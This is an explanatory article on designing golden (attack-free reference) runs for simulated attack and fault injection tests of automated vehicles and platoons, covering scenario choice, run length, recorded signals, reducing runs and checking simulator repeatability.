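# Golden runs in simulated attack tests of autonomous vehicles: how to design them and how to compare attacked runs with them

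## What a golden run is and what it is used for

A golden run is a simulation of one or more vehicles driving through a traffic scenario with no attack and no fault. Testers record it as a reference, then simulate the same scenario with an attack added, such as a delay in the radio messages between cars, and compare the two recordings. They attribute any difference in how the vehicles drive to the attack.

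Golden runs are used in security testing of automated vehicles, in which software does some or all of the driving. This software acts on data from sensors, other vehicles and sometimes a remote operator. Anyone who can corrupt, delay or block that data can change how the vehicle moves, and testers want to know how large and how dangerous the change is.

### Why testers simulate attacks

*Simulation-based Attack Injection at System-level*, from VALU3S, a European project on the testing of automated systems, argues against attacking real cars because field tests cost a lot and can threaten lives. Malik's doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, *On the evaluation of the impact of jamming attacks* (2026), notes that EU directives forbid the deliberate jamming of licensed public frequencies, and that even tests need special permits and closed facilities. Weather, signal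 reflections and small differences in hardware also make a physical test hard to repeat exactly, which is a serious problem for a method that requires running the same test twice. Simulation can also start early in development, when the vehicle exists only as a model or as prototype software.

Simulation is also fast. Malik, Maleki and colleagues (2022), in *ComFASE*, a paper on a tool for attacking simulated radio links between vehicles, ran 11,250 attacked simulations and processed the data in about seven hours on one desktop processor, or a little over two seconds for each run of 60 simulated seconds. Tests that involve the vehicle's real computer hardware are far slower. *FaultGene* (2026), a paper on faults in driving systems, budgets 200 hours for 1,000 runs. However, every simulation result concerns a model of the vehicle and its surroundings.

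A simulation produces a log, and a golden run is stored as one. The traffic simulator records each vehicle's position, speed and acceleration over time, as well as any collision and the vehicle that caused it. A network simulator coupled to it logs the radio traffic.

### The terms, on one example

Much of this testing concerns platoons, which are lines of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate by radio. Each follower has a cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), a controller that sets speed and distance using data received from other vehicles. Ordinary adaptive cruise control uses only the car's own sensors, such as radar. The main CACC in Malik's experiments uses the speed and acceleration of the leading car and of the car directly ahead, and new messages arrive ten times a second. If the messages stop, the follower keeps acting on the last one it received. A car that loses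 contact while the platoon is speeding up may therefore keep accelerating after the leader has begun to brake.

Malik and colleagues tested a platoon of four such cars. The platoon was their *system under test*, which is whatever driving software, controller or group of vehicles the testers are judging. An *attacked run* simulates the same scenario again, with the same settings and one attack added. The *attack start time* is when in the scenario the attack begins, and the *duration* is how long it lasts. The *attack value* is the attack's strength, and how it is measured depends on the attack (in seconds for a delay, as noise power for jamming). A *campaign* is a planned set of attacked runs that share a scenario and a reference.

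In their main campaign, the attack delayed all messages to and from the second car. The team simulated every combination of 25 start times (from 17.0 to 21.8 seconds), 30 durations (1 to 30 seconds) and 15 delays (0.2 to 3.0 seconds), which gave the 11,250 runs. They used one golden run as the reference for all of them.

The example also shows why a reference is necessary. The leading car in this scenario speeds up and slows down in a regular wave, so the cars brake even when nothing is wrong, and braking in an attacked run is not by itself evidence of harm. The hardest braking in the golden run was 1.53 m/s². A tester needs that figure to identify the runs in which the attack made a car brake harder.

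### Where the term comes from

Golden runs predate automated cars and come from *fault injection*, in which engineers deliberately add hardware or software faults to a computer system to see how it copes. A typical fault is a flipped bit in memory. Many such faults have no effect, since the program may overwrite the bit before reading it. To find out whether a fault changed anything, engineers also run the program without the fault and compare the two runs. The fault-free run is the golden run. *Attack injection* uses the same method, but adds the effect of a deliberate attack instead of an accidental fault.

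Researchers were using the term by 2002. *A Software Profiling Methodology for Design and Assessment of Dependable Software* (Hiller, 2002) defined a "Golden Run Comparison" as a comparison between the readings from a reference run, with no faults or errors injected, and those from an "injection run". Hiller's software compared each recorded signal sample by sample until the first mismatch and noted when it occurred. For noisy signals, the user could allow a margin of difference.

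In one of Hiller's experiments, the program under test controlled a system that catches and stops incoming aircraft. Hiller flipped one bit in an input signal 1,500 milliseconds after the start. Until then, the plots of that signal in the golden run and the run with the flipped bit coincide. The input recovered almost at once, but 39 milliseconds after the flip, a signal on the way to the pressure valve deviated from the golden run and never returned to it. The aircraft stopped after 3,522 milliseconds instead of 4,701. Hiller made a separate golden run for each of 25 combinations of aircraft mass and speed, because a recording of a light, slow aircraft can't be used as a reference for a heavy, fast one.

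*An Overview of GOOFI* (Vinter, Aidemark and colleagues, 2005) gives the same rule for another fault-injection tool from Chalmers. Every campaign needs a fault-free "reference run", and a user may reuse one from an earlier campaign only if the program and the settings are the same. Two of the GOOFI team, Peter Folkesson and Johan Karlsson, later helped to write the ComFASE paper, so there is a fairly direct link between the earlier tests on microprocessors and the later ones on platoons.

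Software developers use a similar method called a "golden master" test. They store a program's output, change the code, and check whether the output is still the same. The test detects changes but does not show that the original output was correct, and a golden run has the same limitation.

### The procedure

Malik and colleagues set out their procedure in four steps. In simplified form:

```
# 1. Configure
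scenario = road, vehicles, manoeuvre, radio model, total time
attacks  = all combinations of start time, duration and value

# 2. Run without attack
golden = simulate(scenario, no attack)

# 3. Run with attacks
for each attack in attacks:
    log[attack] = simulate(scenario, attack)

# 4. Compare and classify
for each attack in attacks:
    deviation      = compare(log[attack], golden)
    outcome[attack] = classify(deviation)
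```

Each attacked run in step 3 has three stages. The tool simulates the scenario with the normal radio model until the attack start time, with an altered radio model until the attack ends, and with the normal model again until the total time is up. Before the attack starts, the attacked run is a second golden run, so its log should match the original golden run's log. The attack cannot have caused any difference between the logs in this stage.

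Testers vary the order of the steps a little. VALU3S's *Simulation-Based Fault and Attack Injection at System-level* puts the golden run before configuring the campaign. The order does not affect the comparison, but a tester who already has the golden run can see when the cars accelerate and brake and choose attack start times to match.

In step 4, "compare" produces a *deviation*, a measured difference between an attacked run and its golden run, and "classify" turns it into a label such as negligible or severe. Hiller's program stopped at the first mismatch because he wanted to trace how an error spreads through software. In vehicle tests, the size, duration and consequences of a deviation matter more than the first mismatch, because a car that reaches a point even a tenth of a second late has already departed from the golden run.

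### What a tester may infer

Write *s* for the scenario with all its settings, *a* for the attack, and *y*(*s*, *a*) for the log that the simulation produces. The golden run is *y*(*s*, 0), where 0 stands for no attack. For any quantity in the log, such as a car's speed at a given moment, the deviation is

*D*(*s*, *a*) = *y*(*s*, *a*) − *y*(*s*, 0)

If the two runs differ only in the attack, *D*(*s*, *a*) is the effect of attack *a* in scenario *s*.

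On a real road, nobody can observe what difference an attack made, because a car at a particular moment either meets the attack or does not, and what would have happened otherwise is conjecture. A simulator can run both cases. Comparing them isolates the attack's total effect, including every knock-on reaction, such as a second car braking late and a third swerving as a result.

The conclusion also applies only to one attack, with one start time, duration and value, in one scenario. In the tests by Malik and colleagues, few runs ended in a collision when the delay started between 19.4 and 20.2 seconds, while the platoon was hardly accelerating, but most did when it started before 17.2 or after 20.6 seconds. Any single attacked run would have been a poor guide to the others.

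Comparing an attacked run with a golden run rests on several assumptions, the most demanding of which is repeatability. The scenario and the attack must fully determine the log, so that two runs without an attack produce identical logs or differ only by a known amount of simulation variance. Winter, Chan and colleagues, in *Error Propagation Analysis for Multithreaded Programs*, show that this easily fails when a program divides its work among several threads (strands of execution that run side by side), because the threads may finish in a different order each time. Two fault-free runs then produce different logs, and a strict comparison raises a false alarm. Leeke and Jhumka (2009), in *Evaluating the Use of Reference Run Models in Fault Injection Analysis*, found the same weakness in software whose main control loop has an irregular period. Driving software can have multiple threads or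 an irregular loop period.

The injection technique must also have no effect on the run apart from the attack itself. Vinter and colleagues call such unwanted influence "intrusiveness", and one example is extra computing time that slows the program. If an injector delayed the driving software while altering a message, the delay could cause its own deviation, which the tester would attribute to the attack. The tester can easily check for this by injecting an attack of zero strength, which ought to reproduce the golden run.

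The cars need to drive safely in the golden run. Otherwise, an attacked run may look harmless merely because it is no worse. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a study of two automated driving systems in simulation, the researchers ran each scenario 50 times without injecting any faults. They measured how close the vehicle came to the nearest obstacle in its path and how far it strayed from the centre of its lane. None of these golden runs was hazardous, which made it easier to attribute hazards in the injected runs to the injected faults.

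Finally, the measure must detect the harm. In Hiller's aircraft example, a tester who logged only the corrupted input would have seen a momentary dip, then another half-second of near-perfect agreement with the golden run. The tester might well have called the fault harmless, although the signal to the valve was by then far from its value in the golden run. A deviation of zero means only that the attack changed none of the recorded quantities, and others may still have changed.

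### Neighbouring terms

A golden run differs from a safety requirement, though the two are easily confused. A safety requirement is a condition that every run must meet regardless of what happened in the golden run, such as keeping a minimum distance. Leeke and Jhumka treat specifications and golden runs as different kinds of *oracle*, the testing term for whatever is used to judge a run's outcome, and VALU3S likewise makes the test requirements a separate input to its workflow. The two can give different results. For example, a car that reacts to an attack by slowing down and leaving a longer gap departs from its golden run without breaking any requirement.

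In a simulator, *ground truth* is the exact state of the simulated world, including where each car really is rather than where another car's sensors place it. Both attacked runs and golden runs contain ground truth. Malik uses the phrase differently, for physical tests that show whether a simulation was right.

The word "baseline" is more confusing, since many people would call a golden run a baseline. In security research, though, a *baseline attack* is a simple attack used to judge a more sophisticated one. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, a fault-injection study from 2018, makes this kind of comparison. It timed injections to coincide with situations that a hazard analysis had marked as dangerous, then injected the same number of faults into the same variables at random times, to see whether the timing found more hazards. The random runs were the baseline,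 and every one of them contained a fault. Malik uses "baseline" for a controller without added protection. The platoon with that controller had 1,475 collisions in 3,575 runs, all under jamming.

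## Choosing the scenario, the length and the recorded data

If a scenario never uses the function under attack, the attacked runs will match the golden run and the attack will look harmless. A tester therefore has to choose the road, traffic, manoeuvre, timing and recorded signals with the attack in mind, preferably before the campaign starts, because changing them later usually means running every simulation again.

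Maleki and Sangchoolie (2021) explain most of their choices in *SUFI*. Their tool injects faults and attacks into driver assistance functions in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The scenario is a three-lane motorway, 750 metres long, with ten vehicles. One of them, the ego vehicle, receives most of the faults. It comes up behind a slower car and would overtake on the left, but another car occupies that lane. The run lasts 42 seconds. The vehicles need the first 11 seconds to gather around the ego vehicle, and the faults begin between 11 and 21 seconds, when it is most likely to attempt a lane change. In the golden run, the ego vehicle never changes lane.

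Two later studies chose different scenarios. In *A Security Benchmarking Approach for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Applications*, Malik, Sangchoolie and Karlsson (2025) jammed the radio of a four-car platoon. In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) had some vehicles in ordinary traffic send false messages to the others.

| | Maleki and Sangchoolie | Malik and colleagues | Gaber and colleagues |
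|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Three-lane motorway | Single-lane motorway | Network with junctions |
| Vehicles | 10 | 4 | 1,870 |
| Manoeuvre | Blocked overtaking | Speed rises and falls every 5 s | Ordinary driving |
| Length of run | 42 s | 45 s | 3,600 s |
| Attacks begin | 11 to 21 s | 17.0 to 21.8 s | Set for each attacker |
| Number of runs | 283,840 | 3,575 per controller | 11 |

### Road and traffic

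An empty road makes results easy to interpret. Malik and colleagues simulated a flat motorway in ideal weather with no vehicles outside the platoon, so only the attack could disturb the platoon. The drawback is that such a simulation can't be used to study harm to other road users.

In the SUFI tests, a fault in one car often harmed another. One of the faults changed a number that controls how eagerly the ego vehicle changes lane. SUMO divides the gap a car requires by this number, so a car with a value of 1,000 will move into almost any space. When Maleki and Sangchoolie set the number to a random value between 1 and 1,000 for the rest of each run, 1,296 of 2,000 runs ended in very hard braking or a collision, which they classed as severe. In every benign or severe run with this type of fault, the worst-affected vehicle was the car in the left lane. A simulation of only the ego vehicle and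 the slow car ahead would have included the lane change but missed its effect on the car in the left lane.

An attack has more ways to spread in heavy traffic, but simulating heavy traffic takes much more computing time. Each run by Gaber and colleagues took three to four hours. At that rate, the 3,575 jamming runs for one platoon controller would take more than a year if done one after another. A sensible compromise is to include every vehicle that the attacked car could affect before the run ends and leave out the rest.

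The scenario also includes the settings of the simulated drivers, which can matter more than the road. SUMO, for example, has a setting that makes a car cooperate when its neighbours want to change lane. Maleki and Sangchoolie corrupted the ego vehicle's estimates of distance and speed until the end of the run. With cooperation switched on, 2 of 2,000 runs were severe, compared with 1,980 when it was switched off.

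### The manoeuvre

The manoeuvre has to make the vehicle use whatever the attack removes or corrupts. The platoon's main controller, called P1, shows why steady cruising can fail to do this. With the default settings that Malik gives, its formula comes to

*u* = 0.5(*a*₁ + *a*₂) − 0.1(*v* − *v*₁) − 0.3(*v* − *v*₂) − 0.04*e*

where *u* is the acceleration that the controller asks for, in m/s², and *v* is the car's own speed. The leading car's acceleration and speed are *a*₁ and *v*₁, and those of the car directly ahead are *a*₂ and *v*₂. The last quantity, *e*, is the number of metres by which the gap is too short. The car measures *e* with its own radar and learns everything about the other cars by radio.

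Suppose the platoon is cruising at a constant speed with the correct gaps, so every term is zero. If jamming cuts off the radio, the controller keeps using the last messages, which report no acceleration and an unchanged speed, so *u* stays at zero. The cars therefore move exactly as in the golden run, even though each second of jamming destroys 40 messages in a platoon of four cars.

If the jamming begins while the cars are accelerating at 1.5 m/s², the first term stays at 1.5 even after the leader starts to brake. The two speed terms reduce the car's acceleration only once it is going faster than the speeds last reported. The radar hardly helps, because the last term adds only 0.2 m/s² of braking even when the normal gap of 5 metres has shrunk to nothing. This is consistent with the results of Malik and colleagues, who observed many collisions with P1 but no hard braking to avoid them.

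If the attack sends false messages, the tester can choose the manoeuvre more freely, because a false speed changes the result of the formula immediately, even in steady cruising.

*A Simulation-Based Security Benchmarking Approach for Assessing Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Applications* (Malik, Sangchoolie and Karlsson, 2025) compares two manoeuvres under jamming. In the braking scenario, the platoon drives at a constant speed and then brakes to a stop. In the sinusoidal scenario, its speed rises and falls in a regular wave. Both scenarios used the same radio model and number of cars. The severity of the outcomes depended on the scenario, and collisions, the most severe outcome, occurred when the jamming began during acceleration. *A Simulation-based Methodology to Assess the Impact of Jamming Attacks* (Malik, 2024) explains that jamming that began during braking caused fewer collisions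 because the cars had already started to slow down when they lost contact.

The later jamming study used only the sinusoidal scenario and found the same pattern within a single manoeuvre. Seven of the 13 start times fell while the platoon was accelerating and six while it was slowing down. With P1, severe outcomes dominated when jamming started during acceleration, and benign ones when it started during deceleration.

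An attack can still be dangerous in a braking scenario. By the formula, a car that loses contact just before the braking begins will hold its speed while the car ahead slows. The dangerous start times are the last moments of steady driving, and a tester who spaces start times widely could miss them. The advantage of a braking scenario is that it contains a single event, which is easy to interpret and resembles a real emergency. The sinusoidal scenario covers more phases of driving with fewer start times and tests whether disturbances grow as they pass down the line of cars, but few real drivers speed up and slow down every five seconds.

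A tester who chooses a wave must also choose its amplitude and frequency. In these tests, the leader's speed varied by 5 km/h (1.39 m/s) either side of its average, at a frequency of 0.2 Hz. For a wave with amplitude *A* and frequency *f*, the greatest acceleration is 2π*fA*, here about 1.75 m/s². The hardest braking in the golden run was gentler, at 1.53 m/s², perhaps because the simulated cars respond with a lag. Doubling the frequency would roughly double this braking, so an attack would have to cause much harder braking to stand out.

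Maleki and Sangchoolie instead kept the event of interest out of the golden run. The ego vehicle never changes lane without a fault, so any lane change in another run is a clear departure, and testers don't have to decide how large a difference counts. However, this design cannot detect an attack that prevents a necessary lane change. Detecting one would require a second scenario whose golden run includes a lane change.

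### Settling-in time and the attack window

Simulated cars start with positions and speeds the tester made up, and they need time to reach normal driving. An attack during this period would act on a situation the tester did not mean to study. In the SUFI scenario, the 11-second wait also ensures that other vehicles are close enough to react. For a repeating manoeuvre, the platoon has settled once two successive cycles of the golden run look the same.

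Some traffic keeps changing and never settles in this sense. In the scenario that Gaber and colleagues used, for example, new vehicles set off throughout the first 3,000 seconds. An attacked run then has to be compared with the golden run at the same simulated time, because the traffic is different earlier and later in the run.

The attack window should cover the moments when the attack could affect the result. Malik and colleagues placed their 13 start times 0.4 seconds apart, from 17.0 to 21.8 seconds. The speed wave repeats every five seconds, so the window covers almost one full cycle of speeding up and slowing down. Wider spacing would require fewer runs but might miss the short change from acceleration to braking.

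The golden run can also help to set the window. Some attacks in the study by Gaber and colleagues only make sense when the attacking vehicle approaches a junction, and others need a particular vehicle to receive its messages. The team found these opportunities in the attack-free run and planned the attacks around them. This is reliable for the first attack in a run, since everything before it matches the golden run, but less reliable for later ones. The campaign had 374 attacking vehicles, and once the first had changed the traffic, others might reach their junctions at different times or meet different cars.

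### Time left after the attack

The consequences of an attack can appear long after the attack is over. In the SUFI tests, making the ego vehicle too prone to change lane for a single simulation step led to 1,297 severe outcomes in 2,000 runs, about the same number as when the fault lasted until the end. The single step was enough to start the lane change, and hard braking followed.

Maleki and Sangchoolie also found a case in which the run may have been too short. They corrupted another SUMO parameter, which controls how readily a car breaks the rule against overtaking on the right, in 10,560 runs with cooperation switched on. None was severe, but when they watched the simulations, they saw the ego vehicle trying to change lane close to the end of the run. They concluded that a longer run could have produced more severe outcomes. This is only a possibility, but it means that the lack of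 severe runs cannot count as evidence of safety. A longer run would also need a longer road, since the cars leave the simulation when they reach the end of theirs.

The total length *T* should therefore satisfy

*T* ≥ *t* + *d* + *r*

where *t* is the latest attack start time, *d* is the longest duration and *r* is the time that the slowest important consequence needs to develop. A tester can estimate *r* by repeating a few attacked runs at twice the length. If their outcomes change, the original length was too short.

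The time remaining after the attack should also be similar across the campaign. In the 60-second runs of the ComFASE delay study, the earliest and shortest attack left 42 seconds for its consequences to appear, while the latest and longest left only 8.2. With such differences, a late attack may look milder only because the simulation stopped sooner. The tester can avoid this by ending each run a fixed time after its attack, if the golden run is as long as the longest attacked run.

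### Signals and sampling rate

Recording extra signals takes much less work than repeating a campaign because one is missing. Maleki and Sangchoolie stored the speed, deceleration, delay and path of every vehicle in every run, although they used only deceleration to classify the outcomes.

A car's movement alone shows that it behaved differently but not why, so Gaber and colleagues also recorded each message when it was sent and received, the decisions of the software that used it, and the speed command that followed. The sent and received records share an identifier, so a tester can trace a message from sender to receiver. The team stored the values a vehicle reported separately from its true position and speed, and also kept the original values of altered messages. With these records, a tester can tell whether an attack failed because the message never arrived, because the software ignored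 it or because the car had no need to react, even though the car's path would match the golden run in all three cases.

The sampling rate determines how accurately the log records peaks. In the sinusoidal scenario, one sample every 0.1 seconds gives 50 samples per five-second cycle, and the recorded maximum is at most 0.2% below the true one. With one sample per second, the nearest sample may be half a second from the peak, which lowers the recorded maximum by up to 19%. Every cycle would miss its peak by the same amount, because each contains a whole number of samples. The hardest braking in the golden run could then appear as 1.24 m/s² instead of 1.53 m/s², and harmless attacked runs might seem to exceed it.

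The simplest policy is to record movement at every simulation step, and each message and collision when it occurs. The step was 0.1 seconds in the study by Gaber and colleagues. The same signals need to be recorded at the same rate in the golden run and the attacked runs.

### Reducing the number of runs

The jamming tests combined 13 start times, 11 durations and 25 attack values, which gave 3,575 runs for each controller. Removing half of the start times halves the number of runs, so testers look for combinations to leave out.

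VALU3S's *Simulation-Based Attack Injection at System-level with additional attack models* describes two ways to choose which cases to attack. In *pre-injection analysis*, the tester studies the system and its surroundings before any attack and drops cases that are unlikely to matter, such as high speeds at a junction or low speeds on a motorway. In *post-injection analysis*, the tester uses the results of one campaign to shrink the next. If a driving pattern repeats and the first campaign gave the same results in each repeat, later campaigns can attack just one of the repeats. Both methods need detailed knowledge of the system under test.

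Testers can limit attack values in the same way. Malik and colleagues stopped at a noise power of 0.00001 milliwatts because trial runs above it gave almost the same results. Maleki and Sangchoolie capped the lane-changing number at 1,000 because larger values did not change the outcome class.

They also left out negative errors in the ego vehicle's estimates of distance and speed as too harmful, because these always led to emergency braking. The campaign therefore contained only positive errors. This saves time if the aim is to find unknown weaknesses, but the share of severe outcomes in the campaign then understates how dangerous errors in these estimates are in general.

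A more serious risk is that a rule drawn from one campaign may not hold in the next. With the P1 controller, severe outcomes became more common as the jamming grew longer, up to about four seconds, and then levelled off. Malik and colleagues ran the same campaign on a controller called Ploeg and found only nine severe outcomes, all under jamming that lasted more than eight seconds. A tester who had reasonably dropped the longer durations after seeing the P1 results would have missed all nine.

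Attacks that are harmless on their own can also cause harm when combined. In the SUFI tests, no fault that made the ego vehicle too eager to change lane was severe if it began between 11 and 14 seconds. Post-injection analysis would have removed this period from later campaigns, but Maleki and Sangchoolie tested it again with a second fault, which slowed the reactions of either the ego vehicle or the car in the left lane. When they injected both faults at the same moment, 5,100 of 17,500 runs were severe if the ego vehicle reacted slowly, and 10,500 were severe if the other car did.

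These figures show that a period with no severe outcomes under one kind of fault can have thousands under a pair of faults. They do not prove that both faults were needed, because slow reactions in the ego vehicle alone led to severe outcomes in 146 of 1,000 runs when they lasted until the end, and there was no matching test of slow reactions in the other car alone.

A tester can guard against such surprises by simulating a random sample of the cases left out. If none of the *n* sampled cases is severe, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 3/*n* of the cases left out are severe. For a sample of 300, that limit is about 1%. The check covers only the kinds of attack in the sample, and it would not have revealed the paired faults.

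### When to accept a golden run

Before starting the campaign, the tester should check that the golden run meets four conditions.

1. It runs to the planned end. Some of the faults in the SUFI tests crashed the simulator itself, by turning a setting into infinity, and a log that breaks off early can look like a quiet drive. Gaber and colleagues store with each run a note of whether it was completed.

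2. It meets the safety requirements throughout, including the settling-in time. For a platoon, this means no collisions and no gap below the required minimum. Simulations of heavy traffic may contain collisions even without an attack, and a single golden run is then a poor reference.

3. It exercises the attacked function within the attack window. The tester can look in the log for changes in the data that the attack will affect, then try one very strong attack. If the cars still move exactly as before, the scenario may be at fault. When Maleki and Sangchoolie switched off the ego vehicle's cooperation, all 10,560 runs with the fault in the rule on overtaking had no effect at all. That says little about the fault, because the same fault did change the traffic when cooperation was on.

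4. The tester has stored it with its full configuration. This includes the road, routes, vehicle and controller settings, radio model, simulation step, seeds (the numbers that fix the simulator's random choices) and units. It also includes software versions, which Malik and colleagues list for all four of the simulators they combined. Settings left at their default values belong in the record too, since a default can change when someone updates the software.

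## Checking that the golden run repeats

A golden run can pass all four acceptance checks and still be a poor reference, because the simulator may produce a different drive when run again with the same settings. The difference between such repeats is the simulation variance. Unless it is zero, the deviation *D*(*s*, *a*) includes both the effect of the attack and differences that would have occurred without it.

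In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. In one scenario, the Apollo car passes a stationary vehicle and approaches another waiting at a red light. In 16 of 20 runs, it stopped well behind the waiting vehicle. In the other four, it pulled up alongside, turned left across the other vehicle's path and hit it. If a tester records one of the 16 as the golden run and then injects an attack that has no effect, the attacked run still has about a one-in-five chance of ending in a collision. The tester would then blame the attack for the collision.

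### Why identical settings can give different runs

Some of the variation is deliberate. Simulators use random numbers to choose the background cars, decide what their drivers do and imitate imperfect sensors. If the tester doesn't set the seed, the program may pick a new one for each run. Setting a single seed may not be enough. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, for part of their work. They had to control its traffic and its traffic lights separately and fix the type of every other car, which CARLA would otherwise have picked at random.

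Even with a fixed seed, an attacked run may not stay aligned with the golden run. If every part of the simulator draws its random numbers from one sequence, an attack that causes a single extra draw (say, to decide whether a jammed message gets through) changes which number each later draw receives. Cars on the far side of the map may then behave differently even though the attack never reached them. Giving each part its own sequence prevents most of this.

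The order of calculations can also change between runs, especially in programs with several threads, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. A computer that adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in standard double precision gets 0.6000000000000001 if it starts with the first two numbers and 0.6 if it starts with the last two. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) points out that rounding alone does not harm repeatability, since the same sums in the same order give the same error every time. Results can differ between runs when threads or a graphics processor do the sums in an order that depends on what else the computer is doing. A difference in the sixteenth decimal place can then change whether a simulated car enters a gap that is only just long enough.

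CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, a video game engine. Games have to look smooth on any computer, so many engines let the length of each physics step depend on how long the last picture took to draw. But the step length affects the motion. Suppose a car brakes from 20 m/s at 8 m/s², and the simulator uses the simplest method, which moves the car at its old speed throughout each step. The car stops after 25.5 metres with 0.05-second steps and after 26 metres with 0.1-second steps. A fixed step removes this difference. The tester should also select *synchronous mode*, in which the simulator waits for the driving software before each step.

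The driving software can also add variation. In Apollo, separate modules locate the car, predict how others will move and plan a path. They run at the same time and exchange messages. Huai and colleagues found that the planning module always returns the same plan for the same input. But in a live simulation, a message may arrive slightly earlier or later, so the module works from slightly different data. The original runs produced about 231,000 plans, and a rerun of the scenarios reproduced an average of only 1,116 of them exactly. When the team fed recorded messages to the planning module alone, it reproduced 224,888.

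Other software is random by design. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) tested a lift dispatcher that uses random search to assign lifts. Repeated runs differed even though the simulator was deterministic. They also tested a robot arm whose controller turns random noise into movements. Driving software that plans by random sampling would vary for the same reason.

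### How far repeated runs drift apart in CARLA

Chance and colleagues measured the variance at a simulated T-junction. The cars and pedestrians followed fixed routes without driving software, so the variance came from the simulator and the computer. The team tested three groups of road users (two cars, two cars with a pedestrian, and two pedestrians), with one collision test and one collision-free test for each group. They ran each test 1,000 times in synchronous mode with a fixed time step of 0.05 seconds. They also ran other programs to load the processor and graphics card by up to 95%.

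The log gave every position at intervals of 0.1 seconds. For each car or pedestrian *i* and each time *t*, the team calculated σᵢ(*t*), the standard deviation of the position across the repeated runs. The score for a test was the largest value for any car or pedestrian at any time:

max σ = max over *i* and *t* of σᵢ(*t*)

They wanted this to stay within 1 cm. A limit of a metre could not separate a collision from a near miss, while a limit of a trillionth of a metre would raise alarms over tiny computational differences. (They call the limit a "tolerance", but it is a requirement that the tester chooses. In the sense used here, a tolerance is a measured property of the simulation.)

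| Test | max σ, all data | max σ, up to the collision and at 75% load or less |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Car hits pedestrian | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without collision | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Collisions that involved a car pushed the variation between runs above the 1 cm limit even on a lightly loaded computer. Without a collision, the cars exceeded the limit only when the load rose above 75%. In one test at 25% load, a car hit a pedestrian after about six seconds and its path began to vary immediately. The path of a second car, which was not involved in the collision, began to vary five seconds later. Chance and colleagues therefore recommend ending a test at the first collision and keeping the load at or below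 75%. With both restrictions, the largest variation was 0.98 cm. They warn that these figures may not apply to other hardware and software.

Both restrictions are awkward in attack testing. Testers are often looking for a collision, and it still counts as a result, but a pile-up some seconds later is weak evidence about the attack unless it recurs when the tester repeats the attacked run. The limit on load conflicts with running many simulations at once, which is the usual way to save time.

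Large differences can also be rare. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, the probability that 100 repeats include no such run is 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 74%. Chance and colleagues scored each test by its maximum because an average would hide these rare runs. Their score can still hide them, because a standard deviation is a kind of average over runs. If three runs are 10 cm out at the same moment and the other 997 coincide, σ is 10 × √(0.003 × 0.997), or about 0.55 cm, which is within the limit. It is safer to record the largest distance of any single run from a reference.

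### How often the outcome changes

A few centimetres may not affect the result of a test, so later studies counted *flaky* tests, which pass in some runs and fail in others although nothing has changed. Amini and colleagues examined five combinations of simulator, driving software and type of scenario. They generated 1,000 random scenarios for each of four combinations and 100 for the slowest, and ran every scenario ten times in synchronous mode and, where possible, with fixed seeds. The share of flaky scenarios ranged from 1% to 74%, depending on the combination and the requirement.

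The lowest rate of flaky tests came from a car keeping its lane on an otherwise empty road. The same simulator and driving software produced far more flaky tests on a map with a junction, other cars and obstacles, which is another reason to leave unnecessary traffic out of a scenario. Amini and colleagues suspected, but did not establish, that the causes were the timing of data between simulator and software, or the random noise that both simulators add to camera pictures. They ruled out the neural networks in the driving software, which gave the same output for the same input.

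*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) ran 220 standard CARLA scenarios ten times each. It counted a scenario as flaky if the number of violations of any requirement changed between runs. Of the 220 scenarios, 96 (43.6%) were flaky, and 46 of these had three or more different outcomes. The earlier *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) found a rate of over 31%. With MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. The driving software and scenarios also differed, so the gap is not due to the simulators alone.

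In CARLA, counts of collisions with other vehicles and failures to keep up with traffic varied most, while counts of stop sign violations never varied. Some of the variation in collisions may come from recording errors, because the version of CARLA used has a known fault in its collision detection.

The same study compared sensor readings and driving commands step by step. After 12 seconds in CARLA, the similarity of two runs had dropped below 10%. This figure overstates how much the runs differed, because it is the product of the similarities of all 480 readings and commands up to that point. An average similarity of 99.5% would be enough to bring the product down to 9%. Despite these differences, more than half of the scenarios gave the same outcome in all ten runs.

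Many researchers discard flaky scenarios. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports excluding the 1% to 5% of its tests that were flaky. According to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), very few other solutions exist. Discarding flaky scenarios is risky in attack testing. When a few centimetres separate a collision from a near miss, the scenario is likely to be flaky, and a weak attack could do serious harm.

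### Making the golden run repeat

The tester first fixes all seeds, the time step, synchronous mode, the software versions and the computer, as far as the simulator allows, then runs the scenario twice and compares the logs. If they match to the last digit, and a few more repeats match too, the simulation variance is zero for practical purposes, and any later deviation is not caused by random variation in the simulator. An exact match is more likely with a simulator such as SUMO, which moves cars by formula and does not need a game engine, but the comparison takes so little effort that there is no reason to skip it.

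If the logs differ, the tester needs more repeats to measure the spread. Two runs can easily agree by luck. Amini and colleagues found that, with CARLA's built-in driver, two runs revealed only 37% of the scenarios that varied noticeably over ten runs, while four revealed 66% and nine revealed 95%. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend at least ten runs of at least 30 scenarios, which takes 25 hours at five minutes a run. Chance and colleagues suggest increasing the number of repeats tenfold at a time until the tester is confident that the maximum will stay within the limit.

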